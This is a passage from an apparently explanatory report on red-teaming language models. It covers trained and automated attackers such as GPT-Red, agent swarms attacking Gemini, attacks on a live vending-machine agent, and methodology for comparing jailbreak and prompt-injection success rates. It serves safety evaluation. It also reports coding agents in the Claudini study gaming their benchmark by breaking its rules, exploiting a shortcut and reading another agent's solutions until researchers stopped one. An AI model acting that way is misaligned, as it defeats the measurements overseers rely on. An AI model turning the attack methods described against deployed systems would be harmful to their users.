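The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams of two, all running the same model. Each agent can query the target up to 20 times, so the swarm has at most 320 queries per scenario. The agents read each other's notes and a leaderboard of the best attempts so far. Each team also starts with a suggested strategy from a library that the researchers built by attacking an older Gemini model.

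The table gives robustness scores after 150 queries. The attackers couldn't see the targets' reasoning, and the Gemini targets ran without the extra defences Google puts around them.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
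| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% |

Replacing the weakest attacker with the strongest lowered the robustness score of Gemini 3.7 Flash from 79% to 31% and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 76% to 34%. The three weaker attackers never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, so a tester with only those attackers would have reported a perfect score. The strongest attacker lowered that score to 87%, and to 66% with the full 320 queries.

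These results support the main claim that a better attacker model lowers the score of an unchanged target, but they are weaker evidence for the formula. Average scores across the seven targets were similar for the three Flash attackers (42.1%, 42.1% and 38.7%) and much lower for Argon (23.1%). A single large drop is not enough to confirm or rule out a smooth curve.

The capability gap is zero whenever a model attacks itself, so it also predicts the same result for every model in that case. In this test, however, Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded against itself in 83% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 18%, 3.8 Flash in 27% and Argon in 13%. Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 Flash were about equally good attackers, but 3.6 Flash was a much easier target. No single capability score per model, from MMLU-Pro or any other exam, could explain both facts.

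The three open-weight targets, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all do well on ordinary capability benchmarks, but each lost more than 90% of scenarios to every attacker. Greater general ability didn't protect these models, so whether a new target can outpace a fixed attacker seems to depend on whether its developer trained it to resist attacks.

The absolute figures are weak evidence about Google's products. In a separate check, Kurakin and colleagues left the product defences on and used GLM-5.3 as the attacker in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with malicious goals. GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of them within 25 queries, while an existing open-source attack broke it in 2.

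### What makes a stronger attacker stronger?

Kurakin and colleagues read the attackers' records to see what Argon did differently. After trying the suggested strategies, its agents checked the leaderboard more often and converged on the promising ones sooner. Argon was also better at making the unwanted tool call look like a step the user's task required, and at rewording an injection that the target had treated as suspicious.

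A full library of strategies helped the weaker attacker much more than the stronger one. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, the target scored 91% when the library was empty and 73% when the researchers supplied a full one. With Argon attacking the same target, the scores were 35% and 34%, so Argon apparently had little need for the suggestions. But when the library started empty and the attacker could add to it after each success, the target's score fell to 61% against Flash and 5% against Argon.

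That 5% is the lowest score for this target in the comparison, and the attacker achieved it by using what it had learned in earlier scenarios. Whether a tester should allow this depends on whether the attacker in the threat model could practise beforehand.

Using a more capable attacker lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score more than letting the attacker read the target's reasoning. The score fell from 73% to 61% when the Flash attacker could read the reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, switching from the Flash attacker to the Argon attacker lowered the score from 73% to 34%.

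### Correlation and cause

The more capable attackers in the 600 pairings also differed from the weaker ones in size, age, training data and ability to follow long instructions. A correlation with exam scores can't show which of these made them better at jailbreaking. Panfilov and colleagues found that success correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, and they urge developers to measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. That is a reasonable precaution, and persuasion is a plausible explanation, since PAP relies entirely on it. But models that do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so the pattern is weak evidence that any particular skill was responsible.

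The DeepMind test comes closer to an experiment. Only the attacker model changed, while the software, query budget, scenarios and targets stayed the same, so the change of model did cause the drop. The test doesn't show which of the model's abilities was responsible. Kurakin and colleagues compared five attackers' results with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in software. Argon scored 87.4% on ExploitBench and was by far the best attacker. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%, but their attacks worked about equally well. With only five attackers, this comparison is weak evidence. Small differences between attackers are also unreliable, because the study reports one of the pairings as 11% in one place and 17% in another.

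MMLU-Pro has another problem as a measure of the strongest models, because small differences in score near the top of the exam become large differences in logits. When an attacker's score rises from 50% to 52%, the formula multiplies its odds of success by about 1.15. A rise from 88% to 90% multiplies them by about 1.4, and at that level a few errors in the exam's answer key could account for much of the difference in score.

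### Small attackers with special training

Attackers trained for the task are the clearest exception to the link between general ability and attack success. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) compares several attackers on HarmBench, all against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A trained attacker with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 84.5% of requests. A version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse succeeded on only 11.5%, or 35.5% when it used Crescendo, although it is far more capable in general.

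The same comparison also shows the trend that Panfilov and colleagues describe. Before the special training, the 7-billion-parameter model would have succeeded on 37% of requests and the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family on 60%. Training raised these rates to 84.5% and 91%, narrowing the gap from 23 percentage points to 6.5. General ability seems to matter a good deal for attackers without this training, and much less for those with it.

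*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter attacker learned more than a narrow trick, because it also improved on kinds of goal left out of its training. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now covers work up to 2026, describes trained attackers with only a billion parameters that jailbreak much larger models. A tester therefore can't dismiss an attacker because it would do poorly on tests of general ability.

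The survey also reports a 97.14% overall success rate for four reasoning models that attacked other models in conversation. This fits the idea that capable models make good attackers, but the figure pools four strong attackers, so it can't show how much success depends on the attacker's strength.

The attack method also affects the curve. PAP was the weakest of the four methods overall in the 600 pairings. But in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), it was the strongest attack on the newest model tested, Claude Fable 5.1, even though it makes no revisions and was the cheapest attack in the study. A forecast from the 2025 curve assumes that old methods will work about as well on new targets, and this result suggests that they may not.

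### Will human testers fall behind?

Human ability changes slowly, so Panfilov and colleagues treat human attackers as having fixed capability and suggest that they may become ineffective against future models. Putting a human exam score into the formula gives a rough idea of how quickly their success would fall as targets improve. A common estimate of experts' score on MMLU, the easier exam from which MMLU-Pro was developed, is 89.8%. An attacker with that score would succeed on 89% of requests against a target scoring 62%, 64% against one scoring 80%, 31% against one scoring 89.8% and 11% against one scoring 95%.

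Even the last of these means success on five or six of the 50 requests. The estimate is also an unreliable description of any real tester, because it pools experts from many subjects and nobody is an expert in all of them. Knowing law or chemistry also doesn't make someone good at jailbreaking, so the best human attackers could be much better or much worse than the formula implies.

The evidence on human attackers is mixed so far. In the 2025 study of twelve defences, people collectively beat every challenge in the competition. By autumn 2026, Kurakin and colleagues thought that human red-teaming might be nearing its limit, at least on Gemini. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall to fewer than 1% of the attacks that people wrote for a public competition run by Gray Swan. But those were static attacks, recorded earlier and replayed against newer models. The result shows that old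 human attacks rarely work on these models, not what the same people could do with a few days and a live target.

In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's trained attacker succeeded much more often than human testers on a set of prompt-injection challenges from 2025. The paper says this doesn't mean the attacker is better than people in general.

The forecast also assumes that people work alone. A tester can instead ask a strong model for fifty candidate attacks and pick the most promising. This combines the model's ability with the tester's judgement, and the combination improves with every new model. For an unaided person, though, the DeepMind results agree with the forecast. Three attackers that broke more than a fifth of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash broke none against Gemini 4 Argon.

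## What happens when attackers are trained or automated?

Training a model specifically to attack other models sharply lowers the scores of existing targets, and training a new target on its attacks raises scores again. OpenAI did both in 2026. The new target's high scores are harder to interpret because much of the testing used the same attacker it was trained against. Other researchers have used coding agents to improve attack algorithms and to break published defences with little human help.

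### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and, to a lesser extent, jailbreaks. OpenAI announced it in July 2026 and keeps it for internal use. OpenAI trained it through *self-play*, in which an attacker and a group of defender models learn by competing against each other.

Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as answering a question using a web search. The training software picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits one final attack. The software checks that this attack follows the rules, inserts it and lets the defender continue the task.

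The attacker earns a reward if its attack achieves the goal, and nothing if the attack breaks the rules. The defender earns a reward for ignoring the planted text and finishing the original task, so it can't earn one by refusing to do anything. Training then adjusts both models.

The threat model limits the attacker to changing a single tool response or a few unprotected files. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the text being replaced. It can't see the defender's weights, but it can query the defender a limited number of times and often sees the defender's probabilities for each word. This is closer to an attacker who can practise on their own copy of the product than to one who plants text in a web page and never learns what happened.

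Training attackers against many defenders was important. *GPT-Red* reports that early attackers that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow type of attack. Training an attacker against defenders that didn't learn made it better against those defenders but worse against others. A tester who used such an attacker would overestimate the robustness of every model the attacker hadn't trained against.

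The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI calls the run the largest published one of its kind for safety, but gives no absolute figure for the computing power.

### Results against people and earlier models

OpenAI compared the model GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* post, the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%.

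Some of that gap comes from access to the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human attackers when it had to write one attack without testing it on the target. It did much better when it could test drafts first, though still not as well as GPT-Red. The paper calls the quantity an average attack success rate, so the human figure may also average over many submissions of varying quality. If so, the 13% probably understates what a group of people can do with many attempts, as the low rates per submission did in Nasr and colleagues' competition.

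Another experiment measured the benefit of learning from earlier attempts by comparing independent attempts with the same number made in sequence, where the attacker saw each result before trying again. The attacker, a model that OpenAI hadn't trained for the task, broke more cases in sequence, and the advantage of sequential attempts tended to grow with the number of queries. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern with different models, so sequential attempts should probably be the default when a threat model allows feedback.

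GPT-Red broke nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI's fixed tests had given little warning of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists robustness scores against known prompt injections, some of them delivered through connectors (links to services such as email and calendars):

| Known attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
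| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and function calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | Not stated | 91.0% |

GPT-5.5 scored perfectly on the connector attacks, but GPT-Red still found attacks that worked on it. The connector test also can no longer distinguish GPT-5.5 from its successor.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a live system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, getting a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. This is only one system, but it shows that an attacker can practise on a simulation and then succeed against the live system.

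On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks. On the harder ones, GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Testing only on easy tasks could therefore have missed most of the benefit of training the attacker.

### GPT-5.6 against the attacker that trained it

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol is the most capable. The results vary a great deal with the test:

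| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, where the attacker writes as the user | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded (Sol) |
| Indirect injections, in scenarios like those of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red | 3.77% of attempts succeeded (Sol) |
| Attacks, datasets and a type of task kept out of training | GPT-Red | Robustness from just over 50% to 89% |
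| Stored attacks from the 2025 competition | People | 100% robustness |

The figure for indirect injections comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which also gives 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. In the last row, the grader recorded one successful attack, but a person checked it and found the grader was wrong.

The first two rows give percentages of attempts, while the 84% figure against GPT-5.1 is a percentage of scenarios, so they can't be compared directly. At a 3.77% success rate per attempt, 15 independent attempts on each scenario could break from about 4% to 44% of scenarios, depending on how much the scenarios differ in difficulty.

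The two counts can differ widely. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both for Shade, a trained attacker from Gray Swan. In coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning on and no extra safeguards, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

### Is the test circular?

A model trained on one attacker's output may have learned to recognise that attacker's habits. It may then score well when the same attacker tests it, yet remain weak against other attackers. For example, R2D2, a language model trained to resist one gradient-based attack, failed on every request against a different type of prompt. But Mądry and colleagues' image classifier, which also trained on a single attack, kept nearly all of its robustness against others. The overlap between GPT-5.6's training and testing is therefore a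 reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model's robustness is an illusion.

OpenAI kept some material out of training to address this. It ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding. These are the tests on which robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%. They are good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than a list of memorised attacks. They are also much less flattering than the other rows, since on the worst of them nearly half of the attacks worked. (OpenAI warns that some of its tests contain grading errors and ambiguous cases, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%.)

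However, GPT-Red wrote all of those attacks, so the held-out tasks test whether resistance carries over to new situations, but not to a new attacker.

The live exercise has a similar limitation. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, so the test was adaptive in that sense. During self-play, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the defenders learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when it found another. GPT-5.6's score may reflect one of these dips. To find out, OpenAI could train GPT-Red further with GPT-5.6 as one of the defenders and run the exercise again.

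The 100% score on the stored human attacks is valuable because those attacks come from a different source. But people wrote them in 2025 against older models, and GPT-5.6 was tested on them as a fixed list. The connector test showed that a perfect score on a fixed list can mean little.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has the best available check, although it comes from a competitor. The check uses a newer set of human attacks from early 2026, which Gray Swan built with government institutes and several AI developers. The set covers 28 new scenarios and has 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many different models.

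On these attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely better than GPT-5.5, the model it replaced. An attacker had a 20.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Sol and a 20.8% chance against GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's own exercise, by contrast, each successive model did clearly better than the last.

The two tests also rank the GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders:

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, per attempt | Human attacks from early 2026, within 15 attempts |
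|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The differences in the first column are small and could be noise, but those in the second are large and harder to dismiss as noise. Luna did slightly better than Sol against the attacker that had helped train both models, but was more than twice as vulnerable to attacks written by people.

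This suggests, but doesn't prove, that training on GPT-Red's attacks mostly improved resistance to attacks resembling GPT-Red's. Anthropic tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, and the models may have used a different amount of reasoning than in OpenAI's tests. Selecting attacks that work on many models also favours attacks that are hard to defend against. OpenAI had also been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red for several releases, so GPT-5.5 already had some of the benefit.

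OpenAI's jailbreak results fit the same explanation. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and in OpenAI's test of long, adaptive jailbreak conversations, Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's tests with Shade avoid one form of circularity, because an outside firm built the attacker. But in the coding test, Shade used attacks it had optimised against earlier models, so, as in OpenAI's tests, the attacker lagged behind the models it was attacking. Anthropic had planned to add results from people attacking Opus 5 directly, but was still setting up that programme when it published the card.

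### Testing without the outer protections

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red without the system-level protections that surround the model in its products, and notes that this makes the success rates higher than a real attacker would achieve. Anthropic's results support this point and show how large the effect can be. In a browser test, professional red-teamers (people hired to find weaknesses) succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 without extra safeguards, and in none with its strongest safeguards on. For Opus 4.8, the number fell from 81 to one.

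These safeguards scan incoming text for injections and block dangerous actions, and the red-teamers made only ten attempts per scenario. Unless they designed their attacks to beat these safeguards, the zeros are results for static attacks on a filter. Nasr and colleagues tested four other filters and showed that such results can be poor predictors of how a filter performs against an adaptive attack.

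A jailbreak test from July 2026 did cover complete products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports no reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks below an estimated $14,000 on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The result is encouraging for Sol but is only weak evidence about GPT-Red, because the test covered jailbreaks and the product's other safeguards may account for most of its resistance.

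Ideally, developers would report the model's score with and without its protections, using an attacker that can adapt to each setup. The score without them measures how well the model resists an attacker who gets past them, and the score with them is closer to what users face.

### Agents that improve attack algorithms

GPT-Red writes attacks itself, whereas the coding agents in *Claudini* (2026) write the algorithms that search for attacks. Most of the paper's experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

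The agent starts with a library of more than 30 published algorithms, their past results and a program that scores new ones. It proposes a change, writes the code, runs the test, reads the result and repeats, with little or no human involvement. Every algorithm gets the same computing budget, so a better result means a better algorithm, not just a longer search. The algorithms need gradients, so the attacker must have the target's weights.

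The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that judges whether a message is safe. An attack succeeded if the model judged a harmful message to be safe. The agent developed its algorithms on one harmful request, over 100 rounds, with a limit of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per test. The final test used 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per attack.

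The best published algorithm succeeded on 48% of the new requests. The agent's best algorithms, from two separate runs, succeeded on 75% and 80%. The target's robustness score fell from about 52% to 20%, with no change in the model or the attacker's budget. The researchers picked each run's best version by its results on those same 40 requests, which probably makes the figures slightly too high, but not by enough to explain a gap of 13 requests.

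In the second experiment, the agents never saw the final target while developing their algorithms. They worked with three older, unrelated models and the more abstract goal of making a model output a random sequence of tokens. The researchers then used those algorithms on Meta SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection. The best published algorithm, after automatic tuning of its settings, succeeded on 82% of 50 new requests. The best algorithms from Claude Opus 4.6 and another model, Kimi K2.6, succeeded on all 50.

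Among these figures for Meta SecAlign, only 82% and 100% can be validly compared, because they share a task, a target and a budget. The earlier figures come from different tests, so they don't form a trend with these two. In *Claudini*, the attacker only had to make the model output one fixed word. In Nasr and colleagues' re-test, where the search attack reached 96%, the attacker had to make an agent carry out an unwanted task without seeing the model's weights. Chen and colleagues' 47.1% came from the same family of requests as *Claudini* but from a different algorithm and budget.

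### How much do the agents invent?

The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. On the random-sequence task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best *loss* of 0.12 when it started with the whole library of published algorithms, and 2.12 when it started with only one. Loss is lower when the target model is more likely to produce the text the attacker wants. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 with one algorithm. These results don't show how far the success rates on Meta SecAlign would have fallen. Even the restricted agents had internet access, and Opus used it to find another published method.

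Most of the progress came from combining existing algorithms and adjusting their settings. *Claudini* reports few new ideas, mainly ways to restart a search that had got stuck. A tester using the best published attack may therefore overestimate robustness, because combining and tuning known attacks can produce a stronger one. The reliance on existing algorithms also suggests that automated testing will be weaker for new kinds of system, which have no library of attacks to build on.

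The agents sometimes cheated. Late in one run, Claude stopped improving the algorithm and began breaking the test's rules, for instance by using attack strings longer than the budget allowed and starting from the best string of an earlier run. Its score on the practice request improved greatly, but the changes didn't help on new requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that technically satisfied the random-sequence task without producing a better algorithm. In a separate run, it looked at the solutions of a Claude agent on the same computers and tried to build on them, so the researchers stopped it and rolled it back to an earlier point.

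*Claudini* argues that surviving this kind of automated attack should be the minimum requirement for any credible claim of robustness. That seems reasonable for models with public weights, where any attacker could run the same attack, but only the developer can run it on a closed model.

### Can agents break published defences?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest automated equivalent of the image-classifier re-tests. An agent gets the code of a published defence against adversarial examples and has to break the defence. Success is easy to check, because the only measure is how many attacked images the classifier still gets right.

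The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) separates defences taken from real research from 24 that resemble homework exercises, written to be easy to analyse. *Claudini* cites success rates for the best agents of 21% on the real defences and 75% on the exercises. The version published at ICML in July 2025 has higher figures:

| Agent | Exercise-style defences | Real research defences |
|---|---|---|
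| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences, so the exercises would have been a poor guide to progress. Combining several agents helped on both sets because different agents succeeded on different cases, just as a suite of attacks breaks more cases than any single attack.

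These results are now old. Anthropic had released Opus 5 by July 2026, and an agent built on a current model would very likely break more of the real defences than the 37% broken by the best combination of agents. Even in 2025, an agent's failure to break a defence was weak evidence that the defence worked. Human experts had broken most of the image defences they re-tested, so many of the other 63% were probably breakable.

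An automated attacker can also be barely stronger than the attacks it is meant to improve on. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, describes a trial of an automated attacker called AutoDojo on the AgentDojo benchmark. AutoDojo succeeded only slightly more often than AgentDojo's original attacks when the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers left the trial out of their main adaptive results because it added so little pressure on the defence. They were right to do so, since a high robustness score against AutoDojo would have wrongly suggested that the defence had passed a strong adaptive test. They caution that the finding applies only to that attacker and that model. Other testers can run the same check by comparing a new automated attacker with the old fixed attacks on an undefended target before using it to judge a defence.

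## Did the model, the attacker or the measurement change?

OpenAI has published two scores for GPT-5.5's robustness to known prompt injections in connectors. The model scored 96.3% in its own system card in April 2026, as VentureBeat reports, and 100% in the later card for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% in both cards, so GPT-5.5 looks less robust than GPT-5.4 in the first and slightly more robust in the second. OpenAI may have updated the model, corrected the grader or changed the attacks, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. GPT-5.4's unchanged score makes a general change to the test less likely, but it doesn't rule out a grading correction that affected only GPT-5.5's answers.

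### What can differ between two tests

| What may have changed | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Target version | A provider retrains a model without renaming it | Run the same attacks on both versions |
| System prompt and filters | A product has safeguards that the bare model lacks | Test the same model with and without them |
| Attack and its settings | A newer attacker model, or a wider search | Run both attacks on the same target |
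| Attempts | One per case in one test, 100 in the other | Compare at equal numbers, counting successes the same way |
| Test cases | A hard subset replaces the full set | Compare scores on the cases the tests share |
| Judge | A model that reads the answer replaces a list of refusal phrases | Give both judges the same saved responses |

A tester can attribute a change to one of these only by holding the other five fixed. The change must also be larger than chance would produce. Two scores near 50%, each from its own set of 50 cases, can differ by up to about 20 percentage points through sampling error alone.

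Published comparisons often change two things at once. When Anthropic released a version of its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, it compared that version with the original preview. Both tests used the same kind of attacker, with 100 attempts per environment, but the new version had a new model and new safeguards. The comparison shows that the product improved, but not how much of the improvement came from the model.

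Separating the effect of a new model from the effect of new safeguards requires testing all four combinations of old and new. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time with the old model and old safeguards, 20% with only the model replaced, 10% with only the safeguards replaced, and 5% with both replaced. The new model accounts for 20 of the 35 points if its effect is counted first, but for only 5 if the safeguards are counted first. No single split is correct, so the tester should report all four figures.

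Which safeguards apply depends on how a customer accesses the model. According to VentureBeat, browser safeguards cut successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5%, but they don't come with Anthropic's programming interface (API). The system prompt also makes a difference. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt.

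The same attack can also be run with different settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the best single configuration of an attack fails on some requests where other configurations succeed. Two teams can therefore test the same model with the same attack and correctly report different scores.

### When are two success rates comparable at all?

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing two rates. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and *measurement validity* requires that each test measure its quantity accurately. They draw an analogy with medicine, where it would make no sense to compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, however many patients took part.

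Jailbreak studies have compared attacks that were given different numbers of attempts. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies how a model samples its answers, reported success on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for the gradient attack GCG. But Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses per request (eight under each of 49 settings) and counted as successful if the best one passed, while GCG got one response. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent ones have a 98% chance of at least one success, so the gap is weak evidence about which attack is better.

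Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They took 160 requests from a benchmark of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with the model's randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the benchmark's own results, the success rate was 31% for one plain attempt and 88% for the best jailbreak. The judges weren't identical, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of that jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come from extra attempts.

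The test cases can also fail to measure safety. In the same benchmark, one request labeled harmful was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the benchmark's ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers acceptable requests like these gets a lower robustness score without being less safe.

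### Why newer models look strong on old suites

Attacks usually enter a test suite because they worked on the models of the time. This selection favours newer models even if they are no more robust. For example, 200 of 1,000 possible attacks might break an old model, and a random 200 of the same 1,000 might break a new one. If a tester replays the 200 that broke the old model, the old model resists none of them and the new one resists about 80%, although both have the same number of weaknesses.

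Developers can widen the gap by training on published attacks or on the format of a benchmark, a practice that *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) calls "bench-maxxing". The paper hypothesizes that learning the format may raise scores even if the model never sees the test items. It also cites a precedent in computer security, where researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the datasets became obsolete within two years.

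As this reasoning predicts, *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a model family. The study applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and ran the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models. Huang and colleagues take the lower rates as a sign of better safety training.

That may well be part of the explanation. But every method that needed a target or helper model to build its attacks used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, so the test was static for the other targets. The result shows that newer models resist attacks built on older ones, but not how well they would resist new attacks built directly against them with the same methods.

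Another complication in *JailMeter* is that some smaller models resisted better than larger ones because they couldn't follow the attack's long instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. The judge rightly counted these as failed attacks, but they reflect weak ability rather than good safety training.

To compare two model generations fairly, a tester should search for new attacks on each one, using the same procedure and budget. Replaying stored attacks is still useful for checking whether an old weakness has come back.

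### The Claude Fable and Opus study

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested static and adaptive attacks on much newer models. Its first version, from June 2026, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. An open-weight model that doesn't refuse requests wrote the attacks, and an attack counted as successful only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it.

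| Attack | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Searches several lines of revision, using feedback | 11.51% | 6.10% |
| PAIR | Revises prompts, using feedback | 7.98% | 4.30% |
| PAP | Rewords the request persuasively, with no feedback | 3.67% | 0.54% |
| Static disguises | Codes, split text and role-play templates | 0.18% | 0.04% |

The PAIR figures cover only part of the requests, and a different part for each model.

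The table exaggerates a real gap between static and adaptive attacks. Its static rate counts attempts, not requests, and each of the 7,826 requests was sent in six disguises. Of the resulting 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8, 85 succeeded, so static attacks broke at most 85 requests, or 1.1%. TAP broke 901, which is at least ten times as many, whereas the table implies 64 times as many.

The September revision added Fable 5.1 and raised the threshold for success to four of five judges. It compares the three models on TAP and PAP, with 15,652 attempts on each model.

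| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP and PAP together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| TAP, child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| TAP, cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| PAP, criminal and economic harm | 4.9% | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Robustness improved overall from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then got worse in Fable 5.1. An overall score would hide that the change in Fable 5.1 was mixed. TAP's success rate on child-safety requests nearly halved, while persuasion became much more effective on criminal and economic requests.

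The last two rows leave out attempts that got an empty response. Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Among answered attempts, TAP did about equally well against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's advantage against TAP came from answering less often. Not answering still protects against misuse, but a provider could lose that protection by making the model less evasive. Against PAP, Fable 5 keeps its advantage even among answered attempts. Franco calls PAP the strongest attack on Fable 5.1, but TAP succeeded slightly more often in the study, on 8.75% of all attempts compared with 7.63% for PAP.

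The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is seriously flawed because the attacker also changed, from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to a newer one with 27 billion, as Franco acknowledges. PAP's success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. According to the formula that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to their 600 pairings, an increase in the attacker's exam score from 62% to about 90% could produce that rise on its own. That would be a large jump, but perhaps not impossible for a newer generation of models.

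Franco argues that a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer, so the improvement on child safety must come from the target. But the TAP test on Fable 5.1 also used a different model to pick out possible successes for the judges, who never saw the ones it missed. There is fairly good evidence that Fable 5.1 is weaker against persuasion, but the size of the change is uncertain. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle much of this, but Franco hasn't done that.

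### When the attacker doesn't attack

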